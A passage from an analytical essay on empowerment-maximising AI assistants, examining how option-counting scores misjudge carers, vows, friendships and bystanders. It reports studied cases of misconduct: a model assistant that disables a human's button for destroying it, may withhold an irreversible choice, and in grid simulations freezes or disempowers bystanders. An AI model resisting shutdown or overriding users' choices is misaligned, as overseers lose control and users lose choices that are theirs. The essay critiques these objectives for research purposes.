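His main example compares Resolute Regina and Weak-willed Willy. Each evening for a week, they can go drinking with friends or do one of three kinds of work, and both have resolved to work. Regina nearly always does what she resolves to do, so she has four full options. Willy usually gives in. If he would carry out each of his three work plans only three times in ten, he has 1.9 options. If his friends leave town, he loses the option of drinking with them, but his total rises to 2.7 if he would then carry out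 each work plan nine times in ten.

Côté's sum is close to goal-based power. If each option is a goal, Côté's sum is the sum inside the logarithm in goal-based power, with ζ set to 1. For a woman who can certainly stay in her valley, and who would have some probability of leaving successfully if she intended to, the three measures compare as follows.

| Chance that she would leave if she intended to | Côté's count | Goal-based power at ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
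|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2 options | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One in two | 1.5 options | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| One in ten | 1.1 options | 0.01 bits | 0.05 bits |
| None | 1 option | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the last column, the message is her intention and the result is where she ends up. The scores are the same as those for the forgiving friend because in both cases one of two signals often makes no difference.

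Côté designed the grades for temptation, and they are ambiguous when applied to devotion. Frankfurt describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, to give up her child for adoption, but can't go through with it when the moment comes. She formed the intention and it failed, so the option has a grade near zero. Another mother might be unable even to form the intention. If she did form it, she would have changed so much that she would probably carry it out, so the option would have a grade near one. The two mothers are equally attached to their children, but the second is counted as having nearly one full option more than the first.

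A more radical view would leave the option out for the second mother. *Options as mentalia* (2026) argues that options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves, not things out in the world. This fits a devoted daughter who never thinks of leaving when she considers her future. The same paper describes people from disadvantaged backgrounds who can imagine becoming a doctor, but whose picture of themselves keeps it from becoming an option. Under this definition, the daughter and the discouraged student have the same kind of gap in their options, although most people would want an assistant to do something about the student's.

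There is a good case for counting an unthinkable option in full. Only the woman's own concerns keep her from leaving the valley, and she could go if she came to care about something else. Grading the option down treats her character as an external barrier. It also gives an assistant a reason to weaken her attachment to the valley, since that would make leaving more feasible and raise her score.

The opposing argument is that a score for what people can bring about shouldn't include what they can't bring themselves to do. That seems right for an addict or somebody with severe depression. Côté discusses a depressed person who sometimes can't get out of bed, and says she would rightly see recovery as a liberation because it would restore her control over her choices. He wants his grades to be neutral about value, so the same treatment applies to a workaholic who can't go on holiday. By that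 standard, it would also apply to a devoted daughter.

Frankfurt's distinction suggests treating them differently by grading an option down only when the person would like to be rid of whatever stops them from taking it. The rule would apply to the depressed woman, who would like to be rid of her depression, but not to the daughter, who doesn't want to be rid of her love for her father. This seems the best of the available rules, but applying it takes more than a model of behaviour, because it depends on which of their own motives a person accepts. People can also come to accept things they shouldn't have to, as Costella's would-be doctor did in learning to prefer farming.

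We can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone stays out of devotion or because they are captive. Côté imagines an enemy who can read minds and steps in only when somebody forms an intention, so the victim seems to have plenty of options until they try to use one. Similarly, one woman may never try to leave because she loves the place, and another because her husband would stop her. Records of what they do could be identical. A correct model of the husband would give the second woman a low empowerment score, but an assistant that learned only from ordinary days would have no examples of him stopping her.

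### Options and ends

One possible reply to all these cases is that the low scores are correct, because empowerment is meant to measure options and not how good a life is. Côté, like Carter, separates the amount of freedom from its value, and he argues that this lets people see what they are trading when they weigh freedom against other things.

This answer mostly works as a description. A woman whose friend would never leave her really can't end the friendship, and a carer with no replacement really has fewer places to live. Neither score is a criticism, and people often accept a loss of options for something better, as the insurance survey suggested. But to justify having an assistant maximise the score, somebody has to show that raising it is good for people whose lives don't revolve around having options.

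Cannell argues that almost any long-term goal first requires much the same things, such as knowledge, health, wealth and allies. Over a long enough horizon, the best plans for very different goals therefore start out alike, and increasing a person's empowerment serves whatever they eventually want. On his view, an AI then doesn't need a detailed model of human values. Cannell also thinks that many of those values, including curiosity, status and fun, grew out of a drive for empowerment. He makes exceptions for sex and for the love and altruism that bind people to family and allies.

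He compares an empowering AI to the golden rule. Such an AI does for people what they would want done if they were selfish or looked far enough ahead. That would be valuable to a great many people, including carers, who also benefit from money and good health, and farmers, who are less likely to lose their land if they have savings. But the comparison assumes selfishness or a very long view, and the man who looks after his dying mother has neither, because he wants to be with her this year.

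Byrnes accepts that people seek power of this kind, but denies that it is all they want. In a comment on Cannell's post, he writes that people want to have fun and not to suffer, as ends in themselves. Friendship may have evolved because allies are useful, but it doesn't follow that people want friends for their usefulness. His essay adds that options are a means, and that at some point people use them up to get what they wanted the options for. An AI that cared only about options would oppose this, and would have a reason to make people stop wanting anything except more options.

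Byrnes's example is a future system of smart contracts, which are agreements that software enforces automatically. Suppose the system manages cooperation better than trust and friendship do. An AI that maximised empowerment might install it and remove people's feelings of friendship, and people might then be able to do more than before. Byrnes would still consider this a terrible outcome. The woman whose acquaintances could replace her friend in every activity is a smaller case of the same problem, because her measured empowerment wouldn't fall if she lost the friendship but kept all the joint activities.

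Cannell's replies, which Byrnes prints alongside his own text, partly answer his objection. Cannell argues that people use the power they have now for later ends, so an AI could maximise human empowerment in a particular year, such as 2048, without optimising for what people did with it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the specific problem he raised. Cannell would also have the AI learn people's short-term values directly, and give it a cautious definition of humanity that prevented it from changing people too much. In his original post, Cannell concedes that optimising for empowerment alone might strip away some human values, though not most of them.

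This plan would use learned values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which is a problem for people with lasting attachments. A marriage, a family farm and a promise to look after a parent all last for decades, so empowerment would mostly cover them. They also have no date at which people stop building up options and start using them. A couple who have been married for thirty years were living the marriage the whole time. If marrying in 2040 left two people with fewer options in 2048, an AI that aimed to maximize their options in 2048 would prefer them to wait.

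Byrnes suggests that an AI could instead aim at human flourishing and empower people when that helps them flourish, which it usually would. The secure friend, the grave and the valley would then count for what they mean to the people concerned, without being converted into numbers of reachable states. But the AI would have to know what flourishing is for the particular woman in the valley. An AI using Cannell's mixture would also need to know this to protect her long-term attachments, and empowerment objectives were meant to avoid having to guess what people want.

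## What an assistant does with a low score

A score that undervalues somebody's life does no harm until an assistant acts on it. The assistant compares the actions it could take and favours those that lead to higher scores, so an error in the scores can make it choose badly only if the error differs between actions.

### Errors that cancel out

The method that learns its features from behaviour overestimates or underestimates a person's effective empowerment by a fixed but unknown amount. Myers and colleagues note that this error doesn't change which behaviour maximises the score.

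Adding the same constant to every action's score also doesn't change the behaviour of the assistant that Heitzig and Potham propose. The assistant takes each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term score it predicts for the action, in bits, and β sets how strictly it maximises that score. At β = 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely, and adding eight bits to both scores leaves that ratio unchanged.

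Suppose a man can live in any of four towns and can keep up or drop each of eight friendships. He can reach 1,024 states, which is 10 bits of empowerment, but his assistant's model records only towns, so his score is only 2 bits. The assistant is deciding whether to enrol him in an evening course that would let him work in four more towns. If the course falls on a free evening, it raises his empowerment from 10 bits to 11, and his score in the model rises from 2 to 3. The model is eight bits short both before and after the course, so the error doesn't affect the decision.

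If the course falls on the evenings when he sees two of his friends, and both friendships lapse, he can reach 8 × 64 = 512 states, which is 9 bits of empowerment. The model still shows a gain of one bit, although he has lost one. At β = 5, the assistant favours the course by 32 to 1, whereas the fuller model would give odds of 32 to 1 against it.

The worry about families having children concerns an error of this second kind, because an assistant with any influence over the family's plans could act on the fall in their score. For the man who looks after his mother, the score itself matters less than what his assistant can do about it. A score of zero has no consequence if the assistant only sorts his post, but it could lead an assistant that arranges his working hours to do real damage.

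### Dividing help between people

A constant error stops being harmless when an assistant serves several people under a rule that favours whoever has the least power. Heitzig and Potham's rule, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW), does this by adding up a term for each person that shrinks as their power W grows. The assistant tries to make the sum small. At ξ = 1, each extra bit of power halves a person's term, and someone who can attain k goals for certain adds 1/k to the sum, which is 1 with one attainable goal and 0.1 with ten.

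The table shows the rule applied to the carer in the village and the woman whose job lets her live in any of ten towns. Every reachable state again counts as a goal.

| What the model records | Carer adds | Woman with the job adds | Fall in the sum if the carer gains a bit | Fall if the other woman does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 1 (0 bits) | 0.1 (3.32 bits) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Towns and ties | 0.0039 (8 bits) | 0.05 (4.32 bits) | 0.002 | 0.025 |

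The last two columns give the same weights as before, ten to one in the carer's favour with only towns and 12.8 to one in the other woman's favour with ties. Leaving out the ties lowers one score by eight bits and the other by one, which shifts the ratio between the weights by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. If it had lowered both scores equally, the ratio would have stayed the same.

The choice of variables therefore determines which of the two women the assistant treats as disempowered. Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal analysis, that their assistant would usually split money equally between two people whose power increases with the amount they receive. That fits people who start with equal power, but between these two women the assistant would first raise the lower score to match the higher. If a given sum added the same number of bits for either woman, all the money would go to the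 carer until she had gained 3.32 bits in the model with towns, and to the other woman until she had gained 3.68 bits in the model with ties.

The choice of variables also determines how the assistant would help. In the model with towns, the only way to raise the carer's score is to make it possible for her to live elsewhere, so the assistant would look for someone to take over her father's care. Driving her to choir practice would add nothing to her score. In the model with ties, being able to leave would add only 0.10 bits, while a ninth friendship would add one bit, so the assistant would introduce her to people instead of looking for a replacement carer. She may badly need either kind of help, but neither model contains any information about which one she needs.

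Heitzig and Potham wanted the rule to protect a person's last bit of choice. They prove that at ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who also has one bit can make up for taking somebody from one bit to zero. The protection weakens as more people stand to gain. With two others, raising each from one bit to anything above two bits outweighs the loss. At ξ = 2, outweighing it takes at least four others. They concede that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

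But the rule can protect only choices the model records. The carer has zero bits in the model with towns, so she has no last bit to lose, and an assistant could let all eight of her friendships lapse without changing P. These results follow from the formula, which neither of Heitzig and Potham's two papers tests on several people. Their only simulation had one simulated person.

### Choices that can't be undone

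Lasting attachments often begin or end with a step that nobody can reverse, such as a vow or the sale of a family farm. Heitzig and Potham predict that their assistant would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order to take such a step, and would then obey. They say it would ask because the order may have been a mistake and because waiting gives the person a little longer to change their mind. It would eventually obey because if the order never took effect, the person wouldn't have had the choice at all.

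They work out the first reason in a small model. A person wants one of two outcomes and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time the assistant asks. The assistant commits in advance to a number k, which is how many times in a row the person must give the same answer, counting the original order. If the answers disagree, the round starts again. Each answer takes one time step, at a discount of γ per step. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is then

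C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The top of the fraction is the chance of getting it in the first round, and the bottom accounts for rounds that end in disagreement and have to start again. The results below use a discount of 0.99 and an error rate of 10 per cent.

| Answers required (k) | Chance of ending with the wrong outcome | Average number of steps | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
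| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The best choice is two rounds, the order and one confirmation. A second confirmation would prevent a few more mistakes, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit. If the person erred only 1 per cent of the time, the assistant would do best to obey at once, and at 30 per cent it would ask for two confirmations. As k grows without limit, C falls to zero, so the assistant has no reason to keep asking forever. Heitzig and Potham contrast this with an assistant that maximises a discounted form of channel capacity, which would obey immediately because channel capacity does not account for human error.

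Suppose a woman tells her assistant to sell the family farm, and it asks her once whether she is sure, then sells. The formula doesn't include how much she stands to lose, so with the same discount and error rate the assistant would also ask exactly once before selling a bicycle. The formula also treats errors as independent. That suits someone who presses the wrong button, but a woman who gives the order in the week after her father's funeral will probably give the same answer ten minutes later. Month-long steps would help her much more than extra questions on the same afternoon, and the designer chooses the length of a step.

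The result also assumes an assistant that cares only about the person's power right now, so the second reason for asking plays no part in it. Heitzig and Potham (2025) report that a more patient assistant asks more often. Patience can also lead an assistant to withhold a choice. In another of their small models, a person may have one button that pauses the assistant and another that destroys it, and the assistant decides which of them work. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. A patient assistant that expected the sale to reduce the woman's power for good would have a similar reason not to offer it. The confirmation model doesn't show that a patient assistant would ever sell the farm, because it rules out withholding the sale by making the assistant settle on a finite number of questions.

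A vow raises a further difficulty, because the assistant has a reason to obey only if the outcome is on the goal list. A woman might want to promise to remain in a religious community for life when the list has only two goals, living inside the community and living outside it. She can attain either goal without the vow, which gives her one bit of power, but only the first once she has made it. The vow lowers her power by one bit for the rest of her life and makes no new goal attainable, so an assistant maximising her power has no reason to help her make it. The list nevertheless meets Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state belong to at least one goal. Adding "living there under a vow" as a third goal would give the assistant some reason to make the vow available, but somebody would have to think of adding it.

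Salge and colleagues, who helped develop empowerment, warned in their 2013 survey that a maximiser won't seek a desired state that offers few options. They called this a "clear contraindication" for using empowerment. They were discussing machines with externally set tasks, which they noted conventional goal-directed algorithms can handle. For an assistant, the desired state may be a user's marriage or a house beside a grave. The survey also treats zero empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death. That works as a warning signal for a creature deciding where to go next, but a model that records only which town a person is in gives the same zero to a healthy woman looking after her father.

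### People the assistant isn't serving

An assistant can also change the scores of people who never asked for its help. Yang and colleagues studied this in Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated five-by-five grids that each hold a user, a bystander, an assistant, boxes and usually some walls. The user and bystander plan routes to goal squares, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. The layout generator blocks the user in with boxes and tries to keep the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, either by raising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it, and its reward does not count effects on the bystander.

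After training, Yang and colleagues added up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode and compared it with the total under an assistant that acted at random. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it maximises the user's empowerment | When it infers the user's goal |
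|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates run from 27 to 96 per cent. The difference between the objectives could easily be chance in the first two rows, but it is too large for that in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise, while the other assistant already expects the bystander to move at random. They didn't test this explanation separately.

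The definition counts any fall in the bystander's score, however small. If the rates follow it, a figure near 50 per cent is about what we would expect if trained assistants raised the score as often as they lowered it, so most of the table is weak evidence of systematic harm. The 96 per cent figure is much stronger evidence. The comparison also depends on the random assistant. Where it can freeze the bystander, it presumably does so now and then, which makes it easy to improve on. The choice of layouts matters too. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal, the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment lowered the bystander's in 106.

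Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander ends up with less empowerment if the assistant takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, and takes them often enough that the losses exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. The theorem doesn't establish how common this harm is, so that has to be measured in the simulations.

Their program only roughly estimates the empowerment they define. It has a person take each possible first action, moves everybody at random for two more steps, and records the square where that person ends up. The score is the mutual information between the first action and the final square. On an open grid with the usual five moves, the score is 0.71 bits, whereas the person's empowerment is 4.64 bits because they could reach 25 squares in three moves. The assistant also moves at random in these trials, so its learned behavior affects the score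 only through the situation it has already created.

The recorded outcome doesn't include the boxes, the goals or the other person. In one layout, the assistant parked itself on the bystander's goal square, which affected the score only by making one more square hard to reach. The loss does show up in the bystander's reward, which Yang and colleagues tracked separately. If the two people were friends and the assistant's boxes shut them into separate halves of the grid, their scores would depend on how much room each had, not on whether they could reach each other. The study therefore shows that helping one person can reduce another's freedom of movement, but it can't detect damage to a relationship.

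### Tests with real people

Real people have used empowerment-based assistants to land a simulated spacecraft and, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, to write short programs. Neither task involved anyone's relationships or home. Heitzig and Potham call for tests of their objective with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that a company could run on records of ordinary use. The company would need to know how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and how many goals on the list an average interaction satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. Suppose the list has ten equally likely goals, people achieve theirs 80 per cent of the time, and the average interaction satisfies one. The record of what happened must then contain at least 1.97 bits of information about people's goals, out of a possible 3.32.

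The check also gives a positive number when people fail more often than chance would predict, so it is useful only alongside their success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training an assistant on the check, because that would corrupt the measurement. The check works only for goals that people can complete within a fixed period, so the list could include keeping a friendship going until Christmas but not staying in the valley for good.

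*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the research on real users that comes closest to these lives, examines transcripts of their conversations with AI assistants. It defines disempowerment by whether people remain true to their own values, not by how many options they have. Transcripts seldom reveal those values directly, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment, such as when someone hands over moral judgements or actions that express what they value. By that standard, a daughter who lets an assistant write her nightly message to her father may be giving up something important, even though her effective empowerment hardly changes.
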